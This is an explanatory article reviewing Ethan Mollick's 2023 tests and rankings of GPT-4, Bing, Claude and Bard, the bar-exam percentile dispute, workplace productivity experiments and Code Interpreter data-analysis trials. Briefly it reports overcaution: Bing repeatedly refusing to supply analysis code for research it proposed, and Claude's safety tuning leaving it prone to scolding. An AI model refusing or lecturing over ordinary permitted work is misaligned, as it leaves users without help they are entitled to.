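# Ethan Mollick's assessments of GPT-4 and the other chatbots of 2023

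## The chatbots of 2023 and how Mollick tested and ranked them

Ethan Mollick is an associate professor in the management department of Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. According to his Wharton Executive Education profile, he "studies and teaches innovation and entrepreneurship". He started his newsletter, One Useful Thing, in November 2022, planning to discuss a different management paper in each post. ChatGPT came out the same month and turned him, in his words as quoted by the podcast site Metacast, from "an AI-skeptic to an AI-believer". He is not an AI engineer, and he wrote in *How to use AI to do practical stuff*, a guide he published in the newsletter in late March 2023, that he did not know the programming language Python at all. Through 2023 he tried the major chatbots as they appeared and told his readers, in the newsletter and on Twitter, what each could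 do and which to use.

### Language models and the releases of 2023

All of these chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. The models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the conversation so far, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Mollick explained in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton around 31 October 2023 that two students who type in the same question will therefore get different essays, because a small difference early on changes everything that follows. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true, so the models produce hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

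Seven releases in about eight months make up the field that Mollick was judging.

| Date | Release | Company | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Free chatbot running on the model GPT-3.5 |
| February 2023 | Bing chatbot | Microsoft | Chatbot joined to a web search engine |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Successor to GPT-3.5, $20 a month through ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | Claude | Anthropic | Chatbot aimed at first mainly at businesses |
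| March 2023 | Bard | Google | Free chatbot, running by July on the model PaLM 2 |
| Early July 2023 | Code Interpreter | OpenAI | Mode of GPT-4 that writes and runs Python code |
| Mid-July 2023 | Claude 2 | Anthropic | Stronger successor to Claude |

Mollick (2023) complained in *How to Use AI to Do Stuff*, his guide of 15 July, that no AI lab had provided user documentation and that people were learning from threads by Twitter influencers. His own trials attracted readers who lacked official instructions.

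### Trials without a score sheet

Mollick tested chatbots by typing ordinary requests in plain English and showing readers the responses. He got access to the Bing chatbot in mid-February 2023 and soon reported on Twitter (emollick, 2023) that it had written a class assignment, a grading rubric and then an essay in response, commenting, "Not perfect, but a huge leap." He followed this with a newsletter post on his first day with the system.

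Mollick mostly chose tasks whose results he could judge. He asked Bing for research ideas based on his own published papers, and it suggested gaps in the literature, methods and possible data sources. In May 2023 he gave Claude a 29,868-word book on entrepreneurship that he had written himself. He explained in One Useful Thing's *What happens when AI reads a book* that the test needed an author who knew the book well enough to judge the answers. He said so when a task was outside his expertise, as when he had Bing analyse the American and Chinese markets for AI in precision agriculture. For that test he reported the opinion of Nicolas Martin, an agriculture professor, who saw "some gaps" in the analysis but called it a great start.

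In February 2024 Mollick described his review of a new Google model as tasting notes, "tasting, not testing", and likened it to sampling a wine. He did not use a fixed scoring rubric or run a task many times and count the successes. In One Useful Thing's *Google's Gemini Advanced* he explained why, arguing that standard benchmarks can mislead because developers may train a model on the test questions, on purpose or by accident, and because many benchmarks consist of trivia and puzzles that don't resemble real use. He also said in the post that he takes no payments from AI labs and does not show them his posts in advance, though he had access to the Google model for over a month before the public did.

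A trial of this kind can prove that a chatbot is able to do a task. If Bing produces one usable market analysis, anyone who said it couldn't was wrong. Such results were worth having in early 2023 because many people held firm views about what chatbots could never do.

A single successful attempt shows little about how often a chatbot succeeds, since at the usual 95% level of confidence it rules out only success rates below 5%. Retries make the problem worse. A chatbot that manages a task three times in ten will succeed at least once in five attempts about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), and a reader who sees only the success cannot tell it from a chatbot that never fails. Mollick did retry. In *Power and Weirdness*, his guide to Bing in One Useful Thing, he advised resetting the chat several times until the system cooperated, and described noting which prompts worked in one session and running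 them again in a fresh one. This is good advice for a user, but it makes the published examples a poor sample. Sometimes he guarded against this problem. For one long example in the Google review, he stated that readers were seeing the first responses, unedited.

The programmer Simon Willison quotes Mollick's July 2024 advice to keep an "impossibility list" of things AI can almost do but can't yet, and to run through it whenever a new model appears. Reusing the list at least keeps the tasks constant from one model to the next.

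### The rankings

The looseness of Mollick's testing was less of a problem for ranking chatbots in 2023 because GPT-4 was well ahead of the others. In his guide from the end of March, he wrote that no other general AI tool came "even close to GPT-4". He called Bard disappointing and mentioned Claude only briefly, as a product for business users. He also pointed out that anyone who had never paid OpenAI had used only the weaker GPT-3.5, unless they had tried Bing, where GPT-4 was free.

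By 15 July, Mollick had ranked GPT-4 first and Claude 2 as "likely the second most capable AI system available to the public", a close second for writing. He would "generally avoid" Bard for now because it hallucinated much more than Bing, though improvements Google had just announced gave him some hope. For specific tasks, he recommended Code Interpreter for data, Bing for looking things up, and Claude 2 for long documents.

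Mollick valued Claude for its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Since May, it had held 100,000 tokens, or around 70,000 words. He had pasted whole books into the first Claude "with impressive results" and found Claude 2 much stronger. He could give it several academic articles, ask for a summary, and then question it about the evidence. He complained that Anthropic's efforts to make Claude less likely to act maliciously had left it prone to scolding.

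In the Wharton interview at the end of October, Mollick still counted only GPT-4, Claude 2 and the model behind Bard as frontier models, meaning the most capable available. He said Bard's problem was its "underpowered" model, but "all the rumors" were that Google would soon upgrade it to one that would probably be the first to beat GPT-4, "in the next couple of months".

Google released the upgrade as Gemini Advanced on 8 February 2024, a little over three months later. In his review, Mollick called it "clearly a GPT-4 class model" but said it did not obviously beat GPT-4. In his trials, GPT-4 was better with code and at some hard verbal tasks, such as writing a sestina, while Gemini explained things better and made better use of images and search. The rumour was wrong about the result and somewhat early on the date, but Mollick's diagnosis of Bard held up. Bard had long had connections to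 Gmail, Google Docs and Google's travel tools, but the model had been "too dumb" to use them. With a stronger model, they began to be useful, though still unreliable.

The same review said that GPT-4 had been dominant for "well over a year", which overstates the time. OpenAI had announced it less than eleven months earlier, and even counting from the launch of the Bing chatbot, it had been almost exactly a year.

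Mollick then asked why Google had only matched GPT-4 and not beaten it. He considered four possible explanations: language models were close to their ceiling, Google had aimed for GPT-4's level and had better models on the way, OpenAI knew something that nobody else could reproduce, or it was a coincidence. He thought Google had most likely aimed for parity, but said he had no idea whether that was true. Later releases showed that models had not been close to their ceiling and that other companies could match OpenAI. By 8 March 2024, an update to his guide in One Useful Thing listed three GPT-4-class models, the third being Anthropic's Claude 3, and both Google and Anthropic have since held the lead outright.

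### What was inside Bing

Twice in early 2023 Mollick made claims that his own trials could not support. The first was about Bing. On his first day with it he wrote, in One Useful Thing's *I hope you weren't getting too comfortable*, that it was "not that different than ChatGPT, upon which it is built", and that GPT-4 was still to come. Yet Bing's results were far better. When asked about new businesses for doctors, ChatGPT had invented its sources, while Bing gave real ones, though it sometimes attached them to the wrong fact. ChatGPT's essay on how innovations spread was "an empty shell", while Bing's was several pages long and used real examples. Days later, in One Useful Thing's *The future, soon*, he wrote in a single sentence that Bing's AI "does not actually represent a technological leap over ChatGPT" and that it "far outpaces" ChatGPT on every dimension.

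At least one reader objected in the comments that Bing was probably running on an early GPT-4. Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi confirmed this on 14 March, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, writing that anyone who had used the new Bing in the previous five weeks had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model". GeekWire reported that people had largely assumed so. Until then, according to Neowin's *Yes, Microsoft's Bing Chat is already using OpenAI's GPT-4* (2023), Microsoft had spoken only of its own "Prometheus" model and a "next-generation" one.

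Mollick was right about the size of the gap but wrong about its cause. He credited Bing's internet connection, and he had some evidence. When asked for a paragraph about a meal, Bing wrote bland prose much like ChatGPT's, but after looking up the styles of two food writers, it wrote something worth reading. This comparison shows that search helped, but because both paragraphs came from the same model, it cannot show whether that model was new. To separate the effects of search and the model, he would have needed to test ChatGPT's model with a search engine attached, which nobody outside the companies could do.

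Mollick mistakenly believed the two systems were similar, and concluded that "small changes" can add a large amount of capability. Bing was weak support for this, since the change had included a new generation of model. His broader warning, that capability was rising quickly and GPT-4 would soon bring more, did not depend on that similarity. He readily accepted the news, and his guide at the end of March describes Bing as a mix of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

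### The bar exam figure

The other case began the day GPT-4 came out, when Mollick told his Twitter followers that it "passes basically every exam": 90% on the bar exam, 88% on the law school admission test, 99% on the verbal part of the GRE, "Every AP, the SAT". These were OpenAI's numbers, and he had tested none of them. They were also percentiles, the share of human test-takers GPT-4 had matched or beaten, which the percent signs obscured. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's bar exam score as 298 out of 400, about the 90th percentile, and GPT-3.5's as 213, about the 10th. "Every AP" also flattered GPT-4, since OpenAI had placed it between the 8th and 22nd percentile on AP English Literature.

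The bar exam figure became the most famous of the set. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for its source and found that OpenAI had cited none. The body that writes the Uniform Bar Exam publishes no percentiles. The figure most likely came from an unofficial conversion chart for a February sitting in Illinois, and most February test-takers are retaking the exam after failing in July. The median score in one such February sitting was about 264, compared with 282 in July. GPT-4's score of 298 would rank quite differently against other groups of test-takers.

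| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | ~90th | ~95th | ~69th |
| July test-takers | ~68th | ~86th | ~48th |
| First-time test-takers | ~62nd | ~79th | ~42nd |
| People who passed | ~45th | ~69th | ~15th |

Martínez had to estimate the bottom two rows. He assumed that first-timers' scores follow a bell curve, took the average of 287.6 from official data, and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. On that curve, GPT-4's 298 points beat 62% of first-timers, and 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 therefore beats 31 of every 69 first-timers who passed, or 45%. The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but its results section and this arithmetic give the 45th. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a later study of language models on the same exam, also reports the 45th percentile.

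Martínez then checked the score itself. Across 50 runs of the multiple-choice section, GPT-4 got 75.6% of questions right, almost exactly the original result. The essay score is less reliable, because the lawyers who marked the essays had no official rubric, reported no training in bar exam grading, and at first knew which answers were GPT-4's. The multiple-choice score also depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% with a tailored prompt that included worked examples. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles for that section.

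GPT-4 still passed, and it scored at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates, up from about the 2nd for GPT-3.5. The thread's mistake was to repeat a company's best number on launch day, as many news outlets did. A more accurate post would have said that GPT-4 did somewhat better than a typical first-time candidate but wrote worse essays than most people who go on to become lawyers.

### The field in October 2026

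Mollick (2026) returned to the ranking on 20 October 2026 in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, writing that GPT-4 was "undeniably the best in the world" from early 2023 to early 2024. Twenty models have held the lead since, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. By his count, 180 models are now better than GPT-4 was at its release, and nineteen of those can run on a modern smartphone. Claude Opus 5.5 did the research and made the charts for the post.

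## Claims about what GPT-4 could do in office work

Mollick made three claims about office work between February and May 2023. He argued that tools like GPT-4 could save skilled workers much of their time, and that one person could use them to do work that had needed a team. He also predicted that workplaces would start to change within months, even without better technology. Each claim needs separate evidence, because a tool can halve the time it takes to write a memo without changing a department's staff or output.

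### Time saved on writing and analysis

After testing Bing in February, Mollick concluded in One Useful Thing that it could save "a huge amount of a human analyst's time", though it was probably still making up some facts. In the trials, Bing proposed research based on his own papers and produced the market analysis that an agriculture professor called a great start with gaps. The analysis was a SWOT, a standard consulting format that lists strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, and Bing added tables of competitors.

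Mollick had not timed anything. To work out how much time Bing saved, he would have needed to take the hours an analyst normally spends on such a report and subtract the hours spent checking Bing's version and filling its gaps. Bing also stopped partway through the research task, repeatedly refusing to give Mollick the code to analyse the data it had suggested.

The best-known figure in that post is a supposition. Mollick asked what it would mean "if highly-skilled writers and analysts can save 30-80% of their time". He allowed that "maybe the productivity gains will be illusory", but said that his own experience and conversations with other users made him doubt it. Elsewhere in the post he was less careful, writing that assistants such as Copilot already halved the time for complex tasks like coding and that the new tools would do the same "or more" across many industries.

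Within a few months he was presenting the range as a finding. In a spring 2023 interview, McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on the brave new world of generative AI*, he said that early controlled experiments were showing performance improvements of 30% to 80% on individual tasks. He compared this with steam power, which he said had improved factory performance by 18% to 22%. He was now using the same numbers for performance improvement that he had used for time saved. A worker who saves 80% of her time gets five times as much done per hour, while one whose performance improves by 80% gets 1.8 times as much done. He was also comparing single tasks with whole factories.

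The one experiment he described in the interview was by Noy and Zhang, two economists at MIT, who reported it in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals online in January and February 2023. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email, with bonuses for quality. Between the tasks, the researchers had half of them sign up for ChatGPT. On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, or about 40%. Graders from the same occupations, who did not know which group a text came from, scored the ChatGPT group's work 18% higher.

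That saving falls inside Mollick's range, and it came from GPT-3.5, the weaker model. But the participants saved time partly by editing very little. A third of the ChatGPT group reported submitting ChatGPT's first answer unedited, and most of those who edited spent two minutes or less. The group's work got no better grades than raw ChatGPT output. Noy and Zhang had chosen tasks that did not need precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, and they expected somewhat smaller gains in real jobs, where someone has to check the facts.

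### The consultants and the jagged frontier

Mollick then helped design a larger test with GPT-4 itself. He and his co-authors, led by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and Karim Lakhani of Harvard, released *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* as a working paper in September 2023 and later published it in *Organization Science*. Their subjects were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. Roughly half did 18 tasks for an imaginary shoe company, from proposing products to writing a press release. The other half solved one business case. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants in each half to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in how to prompt it.

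| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe company: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe company: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Shoe company: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Business case: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Business case: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Business case: coherence of the write-up, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

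On the shoe company tasks, the two GPT-4 groups were on average 25.1% faster than the control group, and their work scored 32% higher. Mollick had put the quality gain at 40% when he announced the working paper in *centaurs and cyborgs*, a post on One Useful Thing. The consultants who had scored worst in a warm-up task gained most. Mollick reported a 43% jump for them and called AI a "skill leveler".

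A 25% time saving is below Mollick's 30–80% range. But GPT-4 could probably have saved more time than the experiment measured, because the consultants had little reason to hurry. They could not leave before the time was up, and the firm's performance reviews don't reward finishing early. They may have spent some of the time GPT-4 saved on improving their answers.

On the business case, however, consultants with GPT-4 were right 19 percentage points less often than those without it. They had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them if a user just pasted everything in. The trained group did worst, but the gap between the two GPT-4 groups is only weak statistical evidence that training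 hurt.

GPT-4 users also wrote more coherent and persuasive recommendations, even when the recommendations were wrong. A manager who judged the memos by how well they were argued would have tended to favour the group that made more mistakes. Mollick said the consultants had fallen "asleep at the wheel", a phrase Dell'Acqua had used for recruiters who became careless when given a very good AI.

The researchers called the pattern a jagged frontier. Mollick asks readers to picture a fortress wall that juts out in some places and folds back in others. AI can do the tasks inside the wall, and the farther a task is from the centre, the harder it seems to a person. A sonnet and a poem of exactly 50 words seem about equally hard to write, but GPT-4 could write the sonnet and usually got the other poem's word count wrong, because it handles text as tokens, not words. The wall is invisible, so a consultant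 who has just had excellent help with a press release can't see that the brand analysis lies outside it.

The experiment cannot show how much of a consultant's weekly work was beyond GPT-4's abilities. The researchers used pretests to pick one set of tasks that GPT-4 would do well and another that it would do badly, and the second set contained only one case. Mollick reported that they had trouble finding a case that consultants could solve reliably and GPT-4 could not, which suggests that GPT-4 could already do much of this kind of work. AI's limits have also changed since then. In a later interview, Mollick said that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had overcome well-known weaknesses in areas such as olympiad mathematics.

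### One person doing the work of a team

Mollick's case that one person could replace a team began with a stunt in late March 2023, when he gave himself 30 minutes to market a product by directing AI that did all the work. Mollman (2023) covered it for *Fortune* the same weekend in *A Wharton professor gave A.I. tools 30 minutes*. The product was the Saturn Parable, a game that teaches leadership through a fictional space mission. Mollick had created it with Wharton Interactive, so he could tell whether the AI described it correctly.

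Mollick described the steps in *Superhuman*, on One Useful Thing. He first told Bing to look up the market for business simulations, and then the game. He then asked it to pretend to be a "marketing genius" and outline an email campaign and a web page. Bing wrote four emails, and Mollick judged the first "all correct, and pretty good!" This stage produced 1,757 words from two prompts in 2 minutes and 40 seconds.

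Bing then drafted the text of the web page, and Mollick had GPT-4 in ChatGPT turn it into working code. He did not know what a "hero image" was (the large picture at the top of a page), so he asked ChatGPT and had the image generator Midjourney make one. Bing supplied a logo and posts for five social media platforms. For a video, Bing wrote a script, a tool called ElevenLabs voiced it, and another called D-ID produced a talking presenter.

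Bing generated about 9,200 words in all, and Mollick typed fewer than 20 inputs across all the systems. GPT-4 was slow, so the web page arrived a few minutes after the deadline, which he admitted was cheating "a bit". He never got to the icon the page needed, and the video lacked the extra pictures specified in the script.

Besides the icon, the campaign was missing real customers. One email promised a case study of the game at a university but left the university's name blank. A Facebook post consisted of a glowing testimonial written by Bing, "My students loved it and learned a lot from it", and attributed to an educator whose name was also blank. Finding real customers and getting their permission is a large part of such a campaign, and 30 minutes with a chatbot does not shorten that work much.

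The trial measured speed and range. Mollick had no professional's campaign to compare with his, and he did not send the emails to see whether anyone bought the game. He was "sure humans could have done better", but not as fast. He guessed that the AI had replaced "many hours, maybe days of work" and a team to help, since he had never run an email campaign and didn't know the language used to style web pages.

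When he retold the story to McKinsey that spring, he raised his estimate, saying he knew "from experience" that the job would have taken a team a week. He also called the email campaign excellent and said he had "run a bunch of these kind of things in the past". He may have meant product launches in general, but the remark is hard to reconcile with his earlier admission.

Ten months after the first trial, Mollick repeated it alongside four other jobs, with a limit of 59 seconds. In One Useful Thing's *what can be done in 59 seconds*, he reported five "reasonably high-quality drafts", including a slide deck, a syllabus and a launch plan for the same game. The underlying model was still GPT-4. The work was faster because he had stored the old prompts in a reusable tool and ran everything at once. The rerun therefore shows how easy the tools had become to use, but provides little evidence of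 the campaign's quality.

A proper comparison with teams came later, in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), which Mollick co-wrote. It reports an experiment in which 776 professionals (791 in the journal version) at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, with or without AI. The AI was GPT-4 or its successor GPT-4o.

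In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, on One Useful Thing, Mollick reported the results relative to people working alone without AI. Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, people alone with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average pair without AI did better than about 59% of the people working alone without it, and the average person with AI did better than about 64%. One person with AI therefore matched two people without it, though this was easier than it sounds because the second person had added so little.

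The experiment best supports Mollick's claim that AI can make up for missing skills. Without AI, technical staff proposed technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones. With AI, both groups produced balanced proposals, much as Mollick had produced a web page without knowing how to code one. Pairs with AI were also more likely than other groups to produce ideas in the top 10%, which is a reason to keep the second person. The AI groups saved 12% to 16% of their time, even less than the consultants had. The workshop lasted one day, so it doesn't show whether one person with AI could carry a product through the months of work that follow. Mollick cautioned that longer projects and larger teams might give different results.

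### "Months, not years"

On 2 May 2023, Mollick (2023) wrote in *It is starting to get strange* that work would "start changing in a matter of months, not years", and that this required no technology beyond what companies had already deployed. He had just given Bing a half-written report on the American market for electric cars and told it to find the data and finish the report. He estimated that this cut his work by half or more, and a spot check turned up no errors. Microsoft had announced similar features for all its Office programs, and he expected mass adoption "much sooner than you think".

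Taken literally, the prediction was safe, because work had already started to change. Noy and Zhang surveyed their participants again in spring 2023, two months after the experiment. Even in the control group, 27% had used ChatGPT for their job in the past week. But the participants were people who answer online surveys for money, and they were probably more willing than most to try a new website.

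Mass adoption took longer. Microsoft's Office assistant became widely available only in January 2024, and Mollick wrote that month that many people were "still not even trying to use AI". Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily. A quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of those in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies saw some effect from AI on operating profit, a share that had stopped growing.

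Nobody can now test whether the tools of May 2023 would have been enough to transform most offices, because better ones kept coming out. But if almost half of employees rarely or never use AI at work even with the models of 2026, GPT-4 alone was not going to do it within months.

Studies disagree about how language models have affected pay and jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large language models, small labor market effects*, surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that they found higher productivity but no significant effect on earnings or hours. Its own analysis found that earnings had risen in the occupations most exposed to language models, with little or no change in unemployment. It also describes a study of American payroll records by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), which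 found that the most exposed occupations employed about 6% fewer people aged 22 to 25 in mid-2025 than in late 2022, although employment of older workers in those occupations grew.

The Danish result is consistent with the experiments. If writing tasks take up a quarter of someone's forty-hour week and ChatGPT saves 40% of that time, it frees four hours. The worker can spend those hours on other tasks or take things easier, and neither choice changes her pay or contracted hours.

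Mollick had an explanation for weak effects before most of these data existed. He told McKinsey in 2023 that people were "secretly using AI around you all the time", including some of those writing policy. At companies that banned AI, he said, employees did the work on their phones and emailed it to themselves. He said senior executives handed the subject to committees and waited for advice. He suggested taking a fifth of a company's most creative workers off their normal duties for a week to use nothing but AI, with a million-dollar prize for the best idea. Staff would reveal what they had learned, he argued, only if they felt safe. After the Procter & Gamble experiment he made the same argument, writing that workers hide their discoveries "for fear of making themselves redundant" and that firms need to rethink how they build teams.

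Secrecy could explain some of the data. A company cannot credit its profits to a tool it doesn't know its staff are using, and an employee who finishes early and hides it still records the same hours. But the hours would also look the same if AI had saved no time, so such figures cannot distinguish the two cases. Secrecy is a poor explanation for Gallup's numbers, because Gallup asked employees, who have less reason to hide their habits from a pollster than from their boss. Bans also seem to have stopped some people from using AI. In Noy and Zhang's follow-up, about a third of those who weren't using ChatGPT said that their workplace did not allow it or that they usually couldn't access it during the day. Mollick's evidence for hidden use was mostly what people told him after his talks.

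His other explanation, that firms had failed to reorganise, has better support. AI can affect freelancers without any employer redesigning jobs, because clients can simply buy less of their work. Mollick and his co-authors cite a 2024 study of an online labour market by Hui and colleagues, who found that generative AI had already reduced employment and earnings for freelancers in the affected occupations. Effects that appear quickly among freelancers and slowly inside companies fit the view that organisations, more than the tools, were holding change back. Confirming this would require a comparison of similar firms that did and did not rebuild their work around AI, which the Gallup, Census Bureau and McKinsey figures do not provide.

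## Code Interpreter and the claim that GPT-4 was a data analyst

In his 2 May 2023 post forecasting change at work within months, Mollick also wrote that Code Interpreter, a new ChatGPT mode, had turned GPT-4 into "a first-rate data analyst". He said GPT-4 could now look through a dataset alone, decide what was interesting, clean the data, choose a method, correct its own errors and offer advice. He had been using Code Interpreter for only a few days.

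### How Code Interpreter worked

OpenAI announced Code Interpreter in March 2023, gave testers access over the spring and opened it to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers in early July. It later renamed the mode Advanced Data Analysis. Users could upload files of up to 100 MB, and GPT-4 could write Python programs and run them on those files. According to Latent Space's *Code Interpreter == GPT 4.5*, an essay and podcast from launch week, the programs ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that had no internet connection but included more than 330 Python libraries for tasks such as statistics and charting.

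Code Interpreter worked in a loop. A user uploaded a spreadsheet and asked a question in English. GPT-4 wrote a short program, perhaps one that opened the file and listed its columns, and the sandbox ran it. The output went back into the conversation as text, and GPT-4 used it to write the next program. If a program referred to a column as "height" and the file had "Height_cm", Python stopped with an error message, and GPT-4 could correct the name and try again. Simon Willison said on the podcast that he had seen it make four or five attempts before reaching the right solution.

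The loop removes many errors of arithmetic and copying. A language model that has to average 5,000 numbers by itself produces a plausible-looking answer. With Code Interpreter, it writes a line of Python that calculates the average from the original file. The numbers never pass through the model, so it cannot miscopy them.

Mollick wrote in July, in One Useful Thing, that Python helped keep the model "honest" because incorrect code generates errors. But Python reports an error only when it cannot run the code. A program that averages the wrong column, counts some customers twice or applies an unsuitable test still runs and returns a number. GPT-4 also still wrote its commentary by predicting text, so the commentary could contain mistakes too. Mollick noticed that it often wrote as if it could see the graphs it had made, which it could not.

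### A spreadsheet and some superheroes

In one of his May trials, Mollick uploaded an Excel file without saying what was in it. He asked for charts and descriptive statistics, then for regressions, then for checks on the regressions. A regression estimates how much one quantity changes, on average, with another, and the checks look for signs that the estimate is unreliable, such as a few extreme cases affecting it too much. Mollick found no errors in the code or the analysis but "a couple of small mistakes in the text", including a result that was right in the graph drawn by Python but wrong in GPT-4's written summary. He did not know Python, so he presumably judged the code by whether its results made sense.

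In July Mollick gave GPT-4 a public list of superheroes and their powers. GPT-4 merged and cleaned the tables, and found and fixed some wrong column names. When he asked how to predict a hero's powers from other facts, it built a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. GPT-4 replaced missing numbers with averages, whereas Mollick would have dropped the incomplete data.

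Suppose the list gives weights of 60 kg and 100 kg for two heroes and none for two others. Filling both gaps with 80 kg keeps the average the same, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, falls from 20 to about 14. The heroes now look more alike than they are, and half of the weights hold no information about anyone's powers. Dropping the two heroes can also distort the data. If whoever compiled the list left out weights mainly for minor characters, the remaining heroes are an unusually famous group. Filling gaps with averages is a common shortcut in prediction work, so GPT-4's choice was defensible, but it changed the data without triggering an error message. Mollick noticed because he knew enough statistics to check.

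This complicates his claim that the tool would open data analysis to everyone, which he repeated to *Fortune* in *Wharton professor says 'things that took me weeks to master'* (Pastis, 2023). Code Interpreter let people analyse data without writing code, but they still had to recognise a bad method, and many of the people who gained most from the tool had never learned how.

In July, Mollick said the AI did in seconds things that had taken him weeks to master in his PhD, with "generally fewer errors than I would expect from a human analyst". He called human supervision "still vital" and advised readers to double-check the results and the process.

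### GPT-4 against paid analysts

*Is GPT-4 a Good Data Analyst?* (Cheng, Li and Bing, 2023), a paper from the Chinese company Alibaba, had by then compared GPT-4 with people. The researchers gave the model 1,000 questions about databases on subjects such as sport and apartment rentals, along with the structure of each database. GPT-4 wrote code to extract the relevant data and draw a chart. The researchers ran the code, gave GPT-4 the extracted data and asked for five bullet points of analysis. Hired annotators judged 94% of the bullet points correct. The charts scored 0.78 out of 1 for accuracy, with half marks for minor errors.

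The researchers also paid professional analysts to answer 100 of these questions.

| Analyst and number of questions | Bullet points correct: analyst | Bullet points correct: GPT-4 | Chart accuracy: analyst | Chart accuracy: GPT-4 | Minutes per question: analyst | Minutes per question: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior (30) | 98% | 82% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 13.3 | 1.7 |
| Junior (30) | 95% | 94% | 0.66 | 0.71 | 17.2 | 1.4 |
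| Intern (40) | 86% | 91% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 13.7 | 1.5 |

Mollick's remark about errors fits these figures if GPT-4 is compared with interns. But GPT-4 made about nine false statements in every ten five-point reports, while the senior analysts made one. The gap may be smaller, since GPT-4 scored 82% on one set of 30 questions and 94% on another. GPT-4 cost about five cents a question, compared with $11 for a senior analyst, and a firm could spend part of the difference on checking GPT-4's work.

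Cheng and colleagues did not test Code Interpreter. Their system ran each program once, so GPT-4 could not read an error message and try again. Retrying would probably have raised the chart scores, but it would have helped less with false statements in the bullet points, which GPT-4 wrote after the code had finished. In one of the paper's own examples of good work, GPT-4 reported that two helicopters had two wins each and three had one each, and that the leading pair had 50% of all wins. Four wins out of seven is 57%, so the figure is wrong unless the table held an eighth win that the summary left out. GPT-4 also took the pair's one-win lead as a sign of "dominance".

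A senior analyst in the study called the averages for rugby positions surprising and made a recommendation only on the condition that the data were correct. GPT-4 usually made its suggestions confidently, without stating assumptions. Most of the questions also specified the variables and the type of chart, which left little to decide. GPT-4 did about as well as a senior analyst on five broader questions, but that is too few to show whether it could choose what to investigate.

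### The Census paper

In his most ambitious trial, Mollick uploaded a 60 MB dataset from the US Census Bureau and asked GPT-4 to generate hypotheses from the data, test them and write a full academic paper. It tested three hypotheses with regressions and found support for one. It then checked that result with further regressions, looking for differences between the low and high ends of the range and for a curved relationship, and ran diagnostics on the errors. Mollick wrote that the paper had taken seconds and was "completely solid", though he conceded that it was not stunning, that the data offered little of interest and that he had given no guidance.

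The supported hypothesis was that metropolitan areas with more employees have larger total payrolls. This is nearly true by definition, because payroll is the number of employees multiplied by their average pay. An area with twice as many workers as another would have a smaller payroll only if its average pay were less than half as high. The extra checks could not make the paper worthwhile, because they only tested the same relationship in other ways, and nobody had reason to doubt it.

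Dividing payroll by employees in the same two columns gives average pay, so GPT-4 could have asked whether pay is higher in larger cities, and by how much. This was a better question, since economists do study it and the answer could have come out either way. GPT-4 had the technique to answer it but wrote about total payroll instead.

"Solid" is a fair description of the procedure, if the regressions were as sound as Mollick thought, but it is much too kind as a judgment of the research. The abstract also lists three hypotheses without mentioning that two failed, and calls the remaining relationship "robust".

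Mollick's instructions carried another risk, which would matter more with a less obvious finding. An analyst who looks for patterns in a dataset and then tests them on the same dataset will tend to confirm patterns that arose by chance. Suppose someone examines 20 pairs of variables that have no real connection. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one pair looks connected is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A hypothesis based on that pair will pass a test on the same data, because the analyst chose the pair for its result in that data. The standard remedy is to explore one half of the data and test on the other, where a chance pattern has only a 5% chance of passing again. People make this mistake without AI, but it is much easier to make with a system that can run 20 regressions in a minute and write up the best one.

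### The prediction about journals

After describing the Census paper, Mollick predicted "massive changes" in academic publishing as journals struggled to handle the volume of real but automatically generated papers. A reader commented under the post, in One Useful Thing, that when a paper is easier to produce than to absorb, nobody owns it or has "the burden of defending the analysis". The reader expected such reports to be designed only to look like the product of thought.

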